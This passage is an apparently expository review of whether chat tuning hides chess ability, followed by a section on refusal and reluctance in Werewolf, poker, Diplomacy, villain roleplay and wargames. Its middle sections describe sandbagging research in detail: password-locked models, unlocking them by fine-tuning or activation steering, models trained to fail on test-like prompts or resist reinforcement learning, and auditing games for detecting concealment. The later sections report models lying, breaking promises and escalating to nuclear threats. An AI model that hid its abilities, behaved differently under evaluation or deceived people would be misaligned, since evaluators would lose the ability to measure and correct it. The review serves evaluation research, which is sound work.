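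The rating of 514 is a minimum value, which the researchers also gave to another model that lost all 32 of its games. It is a poor measure of how weak a player is, because even a player rated 1500 would have about a 50% chance of losing every game against the same opponents, if draws are rare. The puzzle scores are more informative, and they show that the language model played terribly without the encoder, even after training on the same chess questions and explanations.

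SmolLM3 therefore probably had very little chess ability to uncover. The test isn't conclusive, because the prompt described the board in words, and a PGN record might have led to better play, as it did for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The version without the encoder also didn't go through the seven rounds, so it might have improved with more training.

Bhaskar and colleagues checked whether QUEEN was repeating Leela's preferred moves. In 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal choices, QUEEN chose a different move from Leela 53.8% of the time. They take this as evidence that QUEEN chooses its own moves. But an imperfect copy would also disagree most often in positions where several moves are about equally good, so the check doesn't rule out copying.

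The need for a lot of training data doesn't by itself prove that a model lacked an ability. The version of SmolLM3 with the Leela encoder but no question training contained an almost superhuman chess network, yet it chose an acceptable move in only 1.3% of puzzles. Making that network's knowledge usable took up to 61 million training examples, judging by the number of steps and the batch size. An ability that a language model learned in its own pretraining should be much easier to reach, since SmolLM3 had never worked with Leela before.

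## Laboratory models whose abilities are known in advance

When a chat model still plays chess badly after fine-tuning, it can be unclear whether the training was too weak or the model never had the ability. Some researchers avoid this problem by building models whose abilities they know. They train a model to do a task well, then train it to do the task badly in most situations, and measure how much of the original ability different methods recover. Others train small networks on a single game or an artificial task and examine their internals to see what they learned and what further training changed.

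### Locking an ability behind a password

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to reproduce strong answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Their password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", which they put before and after the problem. To keep other odd text from triggering strong answers, they added a wrong password, such as a remark about swordfish or the first moves of a chess game, to most of the training examples with weak answers.

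They count a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. For translating French words, a prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that includes a French-English dictionary isn't. A locked model meets this definition by design, because the password brings out the ability without giving any help with the problem.

The researchers took models of about seven billion parameters and locked their abilities in programming, maths, explaining bugs, and multiple-choice exam questions behind a password. They then fine-tuned the models on good answers without the password. For the tasks with long answers, a single example was often enough to recover most of the locked performance, while the multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. The difference is smaller when measured in bits. A choice among four options carries at most two bits,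 so 300 answers carry at most 600, while one written solution can contain several hundred. A chess move carries about five bits at most, so a hidden chess ability might take hundreds of example moves to bring out, even if it is fully intact.

The recovery also spread to problems outside the training examples. Training on one branch of maths unlocked the others. In a model with locks on both maths and programming, training on examples of one usually unlocked the other, even when each had its own password. On the exam questions, how far the recovery spread varied by subject.

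In one variant, which closely resembles the chess problem, Greenblatt and colleagues used the form of the question instead of a password. The model learned to give strong answers to maths problems in English and weak answers to problems in Spanish with a different notation. A few good Spanish examples made it answer well in Spanish too, although the locking data had contained no such examples. If chat tuning had tied a model's chess ability to game records in the same way, a few good moves in chat messages should restore it. Fine-tuning gpt-3.5-turbo on chess didn't work as well, so either that training was too light or the model's weakness was more than a simple lock.

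Unlocking failed when the examples were poor. Locked models trained on answers from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, did better than Llama 7B but stayed below their own locked level, no matter how many examples they saw.

A trainer who has no good examples can still reward the model's own correct answers. In each round of one such method, the locked model answered 640 problems and then trained on its 64 best answers. A model that gets 1% of the problems right produces about six correct answers per round, which make up about 10% of the new training set and which the next round can build on. If it gets only 0.01% right, 94% of rounds produce no correct answers. Accordingly, reinforcement learning recovered most of the locked programming ability but did worse in maths, where the weak model that supplied the bad answers solved very little.

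We therefore can't tell from a flat learning curve whether an ability is hidden or missing. Qwen2.5-3B and Llama learned nothing useful when rewarded only for the correct chess move, but a model with a well-hidden chess ability could have failed in the same way.

A lock might be unusually easy to open if the model learned it late in training. To check this, the researchers trained tiny models to apply sequences of simple functions to strings of digits. Unlocking models that had learned the lock from the start took two to four times as much data as unlocking those that had learned it through later fine-tuning, though the amount was still small.

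A bigger doubt is how well these results apply to ordinary chat models. For most of the tasks, Greenblatt and colleagues had made their models good at the task before locking that ability, so the strong answers were probably easy to reach. Developers don't usually give a model special chess training just before they tune it for chat. The researchers consider their results less informative about accidental failures than about intentional ones.

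### Which methods open which locks

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, steering and fine-tuning as ways to recover hidden abilities from models whose abilities were known in advance. Steering means changing a model's internal activity while it runs, typically by adding a fixed vector. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning could both recover them but steering failed, and only fine-tuning worked on programming, the hardest case.

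Le and colleagues then showed that steering can open password locks if it moves the model far enough. They record a model's internal activity with and without the password, and the difference between the two averages gives a direction v. Every state of the model has some position along v. They replace the activity h with

h − (h·v)v + t·v

where v has length one and t is the model's average position when the password is present. The edit moves the model to position t and leaves the rest of its activity alone.

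In one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the locked state was at position −28 and the unlocked state at +68. As the researchers moved the model from the locked state towards the unlocked one, its accuracy stayed low at first, rose steeply at roughly +31, about 61% of the way along, and then levelled off. Setting the position to zero, a common form of steering, covers only 29% of the distance and recovered 26% of the lost accuracy. Across eleven models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, moving all the way to the unlocked state recovered 94 to 101% of the lost accuracy.

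The edit writes the same few numbers for every question, so it can't supply any answers. The locked models must have kept what they needed to find the answers, and the lock only stopped them from using it.

The method also recovered 99% and 94% of the gap on two of the models released with *The Elicitation Game*, but only 44% on a third. On programming, it worked for three models that specialise in code but was unreliable for a general one. Le and colleagues built the locks on these programming models themselves, so they may be easier to open than the original ones.

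Their edits failed completely against circuit-breaking, which trains a model to redirect its internal activity whenever it handles a chosen topic. The model redirects the activity again after each edit. Such a failure shows how hard it can be to recover an ability with one method, but it doesn't show that the ability is gone.

Different kinds of training also hide abilities in different ways. Le and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make a model fail whenever the prompt looked like a test. The model got 4% of answers right on those prompts and 85% on others, and editing it along the right direction recovered 99% of the gap. But a direction that restores a password-locked model's performance doesn't work on a model that underperforms because of its instructions. To apply the method to a chat model's chess, researchers would need examples of that model playing well, perhaps from game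 records.

Recovering an ability is easier than proving that a model was hiding it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team prepare five models and another try to identify which were sandbagging, or concealing an ability during a test. The second team classified one model correctly using prompts and probes of internal activity, and two when it could also train the models.

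A single correct demonstration restored full performance in every sandbagging model. But it sometimes improved the honest models too, so improvement alone didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Similarly, if one example move made a chat model play better, that would show that its earlier score understated its ability, but not that tuning had suppressed that ability.

Taylor and colleagues found that training a model on tasks where it was not sandbagging didn't restore its performance on tasks where it was. This is compatible with the password experiments, where training on some subjects broadly restored performance on others, because the training subjects were also locked. Training a locked model on good answers that it would have given anyway does little to unlock it. If a chat model's chess ability is hidden in a similar way, more training on maths or conversation probably won't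 restore it.

Fine-tuning remains the standard of comparison in newer work. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes a method that targets attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. The method reveals hidden abilities with little effect on the accuracy of honest answers. The paper describes fine-tuning on a few correct examples as the most widely adopted approach. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found that models trained to hold back can resist reinforcement learning meant to draw out their ability.

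### Old skills under a thin change

Password locks are artificial, because researchers deliberately train the model to do badly under certain conditions. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied what happens to an old skill when a model simply learns a new one. In their main experiment, they trained a small model to count letters in a string, mostly the letter a, and then fine-tuned it to count b. In many of the fine-tuning strings, b appeared once more than a, so the model could often get the right answer by counting a's as before and adding one.

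Some of the fine-tuned models became bad at counting a's, but the skill was still there. When Jain and colleagues removed 5 to 15 neurons, these models counted a's well again and got worse at the new task. A simple classifier could also predict the number of a's from the models' internal activity. The researchers call what fine-tuning added a "wrapper", a small change on top of an existing skill.

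They also measured how quickly further training restored the old skill, using as a control a model that had learned to count b but not a. If the original training had included plenty of b's, the fine-tuned model could count a's again after 100 to 1,000 steps. If b had been very rare, it needed about 3,000 steps, compared with 4,500 for the control. That is two thirds as many steps as the control needed, so the model may have lost some of the skill in that case. However, the control could already count one letter, and a model that had never learned to count would probably have needed longer.

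In a second experiment, Jain and colleagues trained small language models to write children's stories with features such as plot twists, then fine-tuned them to avoid twists. The control model had never been trained on stories with twists. The table shows the share of stories that a classifier labeled as containing a twist during later training to write twists. For fine-tuned models, it shows results for the method that suppressed twists most.

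| Model | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists suppressed, larger weight updates | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Twists suppressed, smaller weight updates | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never saw twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

All three models behaved alike before the retraining, and only their speed of learning showed which ones had once been able to write twists. Almost every percentage in the full results is a multiple of one sixteenth, so each may come from only 16 stories, and small differences mean little. The training loss is better evidence. It fell within 30 to 300 steps in the models that had once written twists, and the control's loss never fell as low.

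The old skills didn't always survive so well. When the weight updates were a hundredth the size of those in pretraining, the researchers could still use classifiers to recover most of the old information from the models' activity. When the updates were ten times larger, they sometimes recovered less. In models whose computations the researchers had built by hand, the old computation changed only when the updates were large and the old skill was no use for the new task. Chess is no use for most conversations, so tuning with large updates could do real damage to a model's chess ability.

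Jain and colleagues cite Kotha and colleagues (2023), who also argue that fine-tuning is unlikely to alter a model's underlying abilities. Kotha and colleagues attribute forgetting to the model inferring the wrong task from the prompt.

An invented example shows how this could work in chess. Suppose a base model is equally likely to treat an ambiguous message about chess as a game record or as a conversation. After chat tuning, a conversation becomes 99 times as likely as a game record, so the model treats the same message as a game record only 1% of the time. If a full PGN header is 10,000 times as common in game archives as in conversations, adding one would raise that probability to 99%. On this view, the tuned model still has its chess ability and needs only a clear sign of what kind of text it is continuing. Having GPT-4o repeat the game's moves may have worked by supplying such a sign.

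### How DPO suppressed toxic text

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined the internal workings of GPT-2 medium, a small OpenAI model, before and after preference tuning with DPO to make it write less toxic text. Each neuron in the layers they studied responds to a particular pattern in the model's internal activity and, when active, adds its own fixed vector to that activity. Some of these vectors make insults and obscenities more likely.

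DPO cut the model's toxicity score by more than half but barely changed any of its weights, including those of the toxic neurons. Together, many tiny changes across the layers shifted the model's internal activity away from the patterns that activate these neurons. The researchers then multiplied by ten the weights that determine how strongly seven of these neurons respond. Perplexity, in the last column, measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

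| Model | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before DPO | 0.453 | 21.7 |
| After DPO | 0.208 | 23.3 |
| After DPO, with seven neurons made more responsive | 0.458 | 23.3 |

This edit undid the whole reduction in toxicity without retraining. Lee and colleagues suggest that the weights changed so little because of the KL penalty, which ordinary fine-tuning lacks.

Their account of how DPO works turned out to be incomplete. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) reports that setting the toxic neurons in several untuned models to their post-DPO activity levels reproduced only 2.5 to 24% of the drop in toxicity, so most of DPO's effect must come from elsewhere in the network. This result doesn't undermine the finding that GPT-2 could still produce toxic text after a small edit.

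Toxicity also differs from chess. It takes little to make a model produce an obscenity, while a good chess move depends on several accurate steps, such as tracking the pieces and finding the legal moves, and an error in any of them can spoil the move. A slight shift in internal activity could so harm chess more than swearing. The DPO training also directly targeted toxic text, while chat tuning mostly just leaves chess out. The study is therefore good evidence that preference tuning can suppress a behaviour without removing its source, but weaker evidence about skills that tuning leaves out.

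### Larger models, and signs of real loss

Several studies have compared the internal workings of larger base and tuned models, and most find that tuning preserves much of the base model's mechanisms. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) found that tuning didn't change where models store facts, but it adapted how they represent those facts and added new representations. The direction in a model's activity that separates true statements from false ones was very similar before and after tuning, but the direction for refusals was different.

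*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on exam questions. Tuning left the attention heads that retrieve answers almost unchanged but strengthened the heads that carry an opinion stated in the prompt. In the ten strongest of these opinion heads, the effect more than doubled. That figure probably overstates the general increase, because choosing the heads that are strongest after tuning favours those that grew most. Across the opinion heads overall, the increase was about a third.

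Tuned models retain some information that they refuse to give. According to *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025), simple classifiers can read refused information from a tuned model's internal activity, and classifiers trained on the base model still work on its tuned version. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) lists other studies with similar findings. One found that when instruction tuning and DPO make a model better at using the information in its prompt, they largely reuse mechanisms from the starting model.

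These findings mostly concern facts and simple answers, but there is some evidence of larger changes. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) compares two ways of tuning Qwen models by tracking their features, the recurring patterns in a model's internal activity. Supervised fine-tuning, the method behind instruction tuning, created many new features and suppressed or removed a considerable share of the old ones, while reinforcement learning left most of the base model's features in place.

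A skill may survive after its feature disappears, because the weights behind it may remain but rarely become active, as with GPT-2's toxic neurons. Still, if chat models follow the same pattern, any damage to their chess is more likely to come from instruction tuning than from the later stage, RLHF, that Slatton blamed.

Reinforcement learning can also make a model less likely to find good moves. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* studies chess models of up to a billion parameters whose training games and puzzles are all known. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that a model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it raised some correct moves from a probability below 5% into the model's top three. But in other hard positions, it strengthened a wrong move that the model already preferred, while the correct move stayed outside the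 top three. This helps explain why larger models solved more puzzles on the first attempt but hardly any more within 16 attempts.

In the same experiments, the better a model predicted human games after pretraining, the more puzzles it solved after reinforcement learning (rank correlation between 0.93 and 0.99). This supports the view that the small Qwen and Llama models levelled off on chess puzzles because they had seen too little chess before reinforcement learning.

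### Reading the board from a network's activity

A probe is a small classifier that reads a fact, such as which piece stands on e4, from a network's internal activity. A linear probe computes one weighted sum of the activity values for each possible answer and turns the sums into probabilities. It can do very little calculation, so if it reads the board accurately from a network that was given only a list of moves, the network has probably computed the board position itself.

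*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) used probes on Othello-GPT, the network that learned Othello from lists of moves. The researchers trained it on 20 million games of random legal moves, and its preferred next move was illegal 0.01% of the time. To test whether it was repeating memorised games, they trained another copy after removing every game that began with a particular one of the four possible first moves. That copy's error rate was only 0.02%.

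Linear probes misread more than 20% of the squares on the board, not much better than the 27% or so for an untrained network. This at first suggested that the trained network did not represent the board clearly, but probes with one extra layer of calculation misread as few as 1.7% of the squares.

Linear probes succeeded once researchers trained them to detect whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, discovered that the network records discs this way, as Karvonen (2024) explains in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that their 64 linear probes, one for each square,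 recovered the board almost perfectly. The earlier failure shows that a probe can miss information that the network contains.

A successful probe doesn't prove that the network uses the information, so Li and colleagues edited the board represented in the network's activity. They changed the colour of one disc, left the list of moves alone, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The predictions averaged 2.68 errors per position without the edit and 0.12 with it. The edits worked equally well for boards that can't arise in a real game.

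Karvonen repeated this work with chess. He trained two small networks, with 25 and 50 million parameters, to predict the next character in 16 million PGN records from Lichess. The larger one made legal moves 99.8% of the time and won 64% of its games against Stockfish's lowest level, whose rating he estimates at about 1300.

His best linear probe correctly identified the contents of 99.6% of squares. If its errors were independent, it would get all 64 squares right about 77% of the time. Probes on an untrained network got 75% of squares right, probably because many squares are empty and many pieces stay where they started. Therefore, only accuracy well above 75% shows that a network tracks the game.

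To test whether the network used this internal board, Karvonen chose a piece the network was about to move and deleted it from the network's activity, leaving the game record unchanged. The table shows how often the larger network's moves were legal.

| | On the real board | On the board without the piece |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| Piece deleted from the activity | 85.4% | 92.0% |

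After the edit, the network mostly played as if the piece were gone, though in one example the edit also made the network's representation of other pawns less distinct.

Karvonen also showed that an untuned network can play below its ability. With probes, he could tell quite accurately whether the players in a game were rated below 1550 or above 2050. He then made a "skill vector" from the difference between the network's average activity in strong and weak games, and added it to the network's activity during play. This raised the larger network's win rate only from 69.6% to 72.3% in games from the normal starting position, but from 16.7% to 43.2% in games that began with 20 random moves.

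The vector contains no information about the current position, so the better moves must have come from the network's own weights. Karvonen suggests that after random moves the network predicts the moves of weak players, which may also explain some of the bad play that Pleiss and colleagues found in unfamiliar positions. Chess ability can be hidden in this way without preference tuning.

No published study seems to have used board probes on a chat model playing chess before and after tuning. Researchers could add these probes when comparing a base model with its tuned version on game records and chat messages. They would need to train new probes for the tuned version, because tuning might change how it represents the board without making that representation less accurate. If the tuned version tracked the board well but still played badly, adding a skill vector would be an easy way to check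 whether it could choose better moves.

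## Refusals and reluctance in games of bluff and conflict

Developers train chat models to decline some requests and to be honest and harmless. This should hardly matter in chess, where a player never has to say anything, but it could matter much more in games that reward lying, broken promises or aggression. A model might refuse to play, or a content filter might block its answer. The model might also play but avoid lying, betrayal or attack even when they would help it win. This reluctance is the hardest of the three to detect, because the model still makes legal moves and just loses more often.

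Refusals and content-filter failures seem to be rare in chess. Epoch AI counted 25 filter failures in 14,800 attempts (0.17%) at its chess puzzles in October 2026. Solving all 25 would have raised the average score by only 0.17 percentage points, though a single model's score could have risen more if it had most of the failures. A slightly newer version of the test had no filter failures in 400 attempts, but at the earlier rate that would happen by chance about half the time. None of the chess studies described above reports outright refusals as a common cause of failure.

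### Lying in Werewolf

In Kaggle's version of the party game Werewolf, two of the eight players are secretly werewolves and know each other's role. The others are a seer, a doctor and four ordinary villagers. Each night the werewolves choose a victim, the doctor protects one player and the seer learns one player's role. By day the survivors talk and vote on whom to exile. The village wins if it exiles both werewolves. The werewolves win once they make up half of the survivors, so they have to pass as villagers until then.

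Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ran 31,472 games between eight models. A model's rating is roughly its win rate minus that of strong rivals, in percentage points, with more weight on the roles that best separate the models. Gemini 3 Pro came first with 0.10 and GPT-5 mini last with −6.78.

Refusal training doesn't seem to explain the results by role. Both Gemini 3 models did well as werewolves and as villagers, and GPT-5 mini did badly in every role. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning did worse as the seer, which a reluctance to lie can't easily explain, because the seer's main task is to convince the others of something true.

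Missing memory also probably doesn't explain most of the differences. Each model received a log of everything it had observed and its own earlier reasoning, and the software dropped the oldest part only when the log grew too long. Refusals would be harder to spot, because the software filters violent or inappropriate language and a model that repeatedly gives unreadable answers forfeits its turn. A model that refused to play a werewolf might therefore just look like a quiet player.

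A smaller benchmark, Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals*, rates models separately as wolves and as villagers. Grok 4 is 221 Elo points ahead of Kimi-K2 as a villager (1312 against 1091) but 34 points behind it as a wolf (1134 against 1168). Each pair of models played only ten matches, so the 34-point gap is weak evidence that Kimi-K2 is the better wolf, but Grok 4's advantage seems to disappear when it has to deceive.

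Grok 4, however, wasn't reluctant to lie. In one game the real seer exposed it as a wolf, and it replied that it was the seer and its accuser was the wolf. The last undecided villager believed it. Foaster attributes Grok 4's losses to clumsy teamwork, because its two wolves defended each other so openly that careful villagers noticed. Kimi-K2 lied just as boldly. After it accidentally revealed whom the wolves had attacked, it claimed to be the witch, the only villager who could have known this.

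These are selected examples, and lying is difficult to measure across many games. In *Tells of a Lying Machine*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) analysed 5,404 public messages from 150 Chinese Werewolf games between 12 models. The wolves expressed both more certainty and more uncertainty than ordinary villagers. Cui and colleagues didn't check which statements were true, so their results show that models talk differently as wolves but not how often they lie. Six models still sounded more certain when told they were wolves but asked to speak with a villager's goals. Some of the difference may therefore come from the assigned identity rather than an attempt to deceive.

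*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a study of the game Among Us, reports that earlier research often found reasoning models to be better at deceiving than at detecting deception. If refusal training were the main obstacle in such games, we would expect models to be worse at deceiving.

### Bluffing in poker

Poker players deceive each other with bets, so a model can bluff without writing anything false. In Kaggle's two-player Texas hold'em, each pair of models played 20,000 hands. The organisers dealt every sequence of cards twice, with the seats swapped, to reduce the effect of luck. The table gives each model's winnings in big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) per 100 hands. The last two columns show how each model responded when it had posted the big blind and its opponent raised.

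| Model | Werewolf rating | Poker winnings | Folds to a raise | Raises again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.10 | −15.2 | 43.8% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.36 | 5.5 | 34.2% | 16.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.12 | 46.6 | 7.6% | 35.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.31 | 17.6 | 22.8% | 12.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −3.67 | 12.8 | 14.4% | 16.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | −5.23 | −19.2 | 23.5% | 31.1% |
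| Grok 4 | −5.28 | 27.1 | 12.5% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | −6.78 | −94.9 | 20.8% | 18.3% |

Gemini 3 Pro played the most timid poker in the group, more likely because its strategy was poor than because its training had made it avoid bluffing. Folding as often as it did gives up too many pots in a two-player game, and the same model came first in Werewolf, where it had to deceive others in words. Claude Opus 4.5 also seldom re-raised, yet it made a healthy profit. GPT-5 mini bet on almost every hand it could open and lost far more than any other model, so willingness to bet isn't enough to win.

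Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues used the prompt to tell the models to maximise their expected winnings, because a model might otherwise play cautiously to protect its chips, or play to entertain. They also gave each model the full history of up to 100 hands against the same opponent and showed both players' cards after every hand, so the models had plenty of information about who was bluffing. If a model gave two illegal answers in a row, the software checked or folded for it. Refusals would therefore look like timid play in the table, although nothing suggests they were common.

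Other poker results also point to weak strategy. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* reports that o3 won a 2025 tournament of nine models, most of which struggled with position and basic maths as well as bluffing. There is no obvious reason for refusal training to harm a model's arithmetic. GPT-5.2, which finished first at Kaggle, also finished first in Vals AI's *Poker Agent*, a ten-seat benchmark with 17 models. Good poker also requires some unpredictability, which tuning reduced in Llama 3.1, so a tuned model could bluff badly without being reluctant to bluff.

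All these benchmarks compare finished models from different companies. The models differ in size, training data and reasoning as well as in refusal training, so the benchmarks can't separate these effects.

### Promises in Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven powers fight over Europe in 1901, and the first to control 18 of the 34 supply centres wins. Players negotiate and then secretly write their orders. All units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended province usually needs support from a second unit. That unit often belongs to an ally, who is free to break a promise to help.

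Every's *AI Diplomacy* describes games launched in June 2025 among 18 models. OpenAI's o3 schemed and manipulated the others, while Claude often chose peace over victory. In one game, according to Every's *Would Your LLM Ever Lie to You*, o3 led a coalition against Germany while secretly keeping Germany alive, then took the victory for itself. In Product Hunt's *AI Diplomacy*, the game's makers wrote that Claude 4 Opus "refused to betray anyone—even when losing". Claude showed reluctance rather than outright refusal, since it kept playing, and this is the clearest example of reluctant play in any of these games. But the evidence comes from descriptions of memorable games, without a count of how often each model lied.

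In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) counted broken promises. They had each of four models play France in eight games and used GPT-4o to find the promises and check them against the next orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51.2%.

However, models can also break promises by mistake. Duffy and colleagues included failures to act in their count, and the models broke between 66% and 76% of their promises to support another unit. Many of these failures may be mistakes, because general-purpose models get support orders wrong more often than any other kind. Promises to stay neutral are much easier to keep, so they give better evidence that models differ in their willingness to betray. Gemini broke 10.4% of those promises and Kimi-K2 broke 29.9%.

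Kimi-K2 also made more promises of joint attacks, which every model broke often. If it had made the same mix of promises as Gemini but still broken each type at its own rate, its overall rate of broken promises would have fallen only to about 48%, so the mix explains little of the gap. However, the checking was rough. GPT-4o's judgements of 50 test messages at different temperature settings agreed 84% of the time, which is only moderate agreement after allowing for chance.

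Alliances may also restrain models that are willing to lie. o3 outscored Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points without negotiation but by only 0.65 points with it, and the smaller lead could easily be chance. Duffy and colleagues suggest that good relationships make o3 hesitate to take territory from its allies. But Kimi-K2 may also gain more from talking than o3 does, so the result doesn't establish reluctance.

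The prompt had a larger effect. With the original instructions, Mistral-Small ordered its units to stay put 58.9% of the time. Prompts rewritten to encourage attacks cut this to 24.1%. With the most aggressive prompt, a related model, Devstral-Small, won nine of ten games as France, up from three. Neither model's weights had changed, so most of the passivity came from how the researchers described the task rather than from a trained tendency to avoid attacking.

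Each model kept a private diary, but more memory didn't always help. Devstral-Small gave more valid and successful orders when the researchers removed the record of past orders from its prompt, because it tended to copy them. In another experiment, the researchers told models to win over hostile powers by lying. The models complied, and lying worked better than reasoning or appeals to fairness.

Simpler games also show large differences between companies' models. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), players decide how many of 20 tokens to contribute to their group. Without communication, Claude cooperated in 100% of cases, Gemini in 96%, Grok in 16% and Qwen in none. Grok contributed little but almost never deceived anyone, while Qwen broke 13.3% of its 143 explicit promises. A model can therefore be selfish but honest, which a test of cooperation alone would not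 show. In a repeated game, Anthropic's model was the most forgiving after a betrayal, according to 404 Media's *Gemini Is Strict and Punitive While ChatGPT Is Catastrophically Cooperative, Researchers Say*.

In the sustainability game of *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), the share of models' announcements about their next turn that were false also rose from 44% to 65% when the rules permitted lying. Most of the increase came from models that announced one target and attacked another. Some of the other false announcements were threats that a model didn't carry out, perhaps because its plan changed. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) found that frontier models easily break public promises for their own benefit, but it prompted them to maximise their outcome, and they might keep those promises under a neutral prompt.

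### Playing villains

Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, argue most directly that safety training makes a model worse at playing a role. They asked 18 models and model settings to act as 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. Another language model looked for words and actions that didn't fit the character. Each score starts at 5 and falls with the number and severity of these lapses, and longer dialogues earn a small bonus. The last two columns cover seven models that can run with reasoning on or off.

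| Character | All models | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral paragon | 3.21 | 3.23 | 3.23 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 | 3.14 | 3.09 |
| Egoist | 2.71 | 2.74 | 2.69 |
| Villain | 2.62 | 2.59 | 2.57 |

Scores drop most where characters become selfish, not where they become evil. Yi and colleagues tested one change to the prompt's wording, and it made little difference. Villains scored 2.61 when the prompt told the model it was the character and 2.60 when it told the model to play the character.

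The models rarely had trouble being nasty enough. In one scene, a manipulative queen tries to talk her way into a suspicious king's tower. GLM-4.6, the best villain, wrote a tense exchange of hints and provocations, while Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match with insults and shoving. Claude could have written the scene this way because it has learned to avoid deceit more than rudeness, but weak dialogue writing could also explain it.

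Yi and colleagues conclude that performance suffers most in the most safety-trained models, citing Claude, which ranks near the top as a chatbot and between 10th and 16th as a villain. The rest of their data fits this less well. Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3 were the worst at playing villains, and Grok 4 scored the same 2.54 as Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning. Qwen3-Max's score fell by 0.65 from flawed heroes to egoists and Grok 4's by 0.56, compared with 0.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The study relies on reputation to identify heavily safety-trained models and includes no base model, so it can't show how much of any drop the training caused.

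On average, the models lost more points for negative traits than for positive ones. But they lost more when playing villains described as loyal (3.74) than villains described as manipulative (3.39) or cruel (3.33), which suggests that characters with conflicting traits are hard to play for reasons unrelated to safety.

### Wargames and a base model

*Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (Pan, Chan and colleagues, 2023) found a tension between winning and behaving well in MACHIAVELLI, its benchmark of 134 text adventures labelled for deception, harm and the pursuit of power. Agents trained to collect points tended to behave less ethically. Prompting language models to act morally reduced the harm they did but also lowered their scores somewhat. An instruction alone can therefore make a model play more gently and score less, though the paper did not compare models before and after refusal training.

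Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, came closer to comparing a model before and after tuning. They put GPT-4's base model, the tuned GPT-4 and models from other companies in charge of simulated nations. All the models tended to escalate conflicts. The base model was the most unpredictable and chose the most severe actions, including nuclear strikes, more often than the tuned models.

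The comparison can't isolate the effect of refusal training, because the tuned GPT-4 had also been through instruction tuning and preference tuning. It also doesn't show that tuning restrained an aggressive player. The base model may have escalated because it continues text, and stories about nuclear crises often end in war. The study also measured how much the models escalated, not how well they played, and launching missiles for no good reason isn't better play than holding back.

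Newer models still escalate. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), all the models made nuclear threats. Claude typically escalated to about 850 on a scale where 1,000 means all-out nuclear war, and never went above 850. Only Gemini deliberately chose 1,000. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a random accident in the simulation raised a lower choice. Anthropic's models were peaceful in Diplomacy, but in this game they were willing to threaten and escalate up to a limit. The study suggests that Claude learned this limit in training, but comparing it with Gemini and GPT can't show at which stage.

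### When reluctance is the intended result

A cleaner test would compare one model before and after refusal training, with both versions playing both sides of Werewolf from the same prompts. Suppose the model's win rate fell from 50% to 40% as a werewolf but only from 50% to 48% as a villager. About eight of the ten lost points would be specific to the deceptive role. If explicitly instructing the model to lie for the sake of the game restored its win rate, the model would still have the ability to deceive. The version before refusal training should already follow instructions, or the test would have the same problem as the wargame with GPT-4's base model.

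Even a clear loss in such a test isn't necessarily a defect. Developers want assistants that keep their word, and a model that stays loyal to its allies while losing at Diplomacy may be behaving as its developers intended. In that case, the developers deliberately hid one of the model's abilities.

The objection to refusing to bluff is that everyone at a poker table has agreed to be bluffed. Yi and colleagues want training that teaches models to distinguish harmful content from fictional villainy. A model that can't do this is less useful to a novelist or a game designer. But a model that lies whenever it believes it is in a game could be dangerous if it is mistaken.

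Reluctance is also a problem for safety testing. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) presents Werewolf as a way to study, without real consequences, how well models deceive. A reluctant model would look less capable of deception than it is, and a more forceful prompt might produce very different behaviour. Testers who want to know what a model can do should therefore tell it plainly that deception is part of the game, and test it separately with a neutral prompt to see what it does by default.
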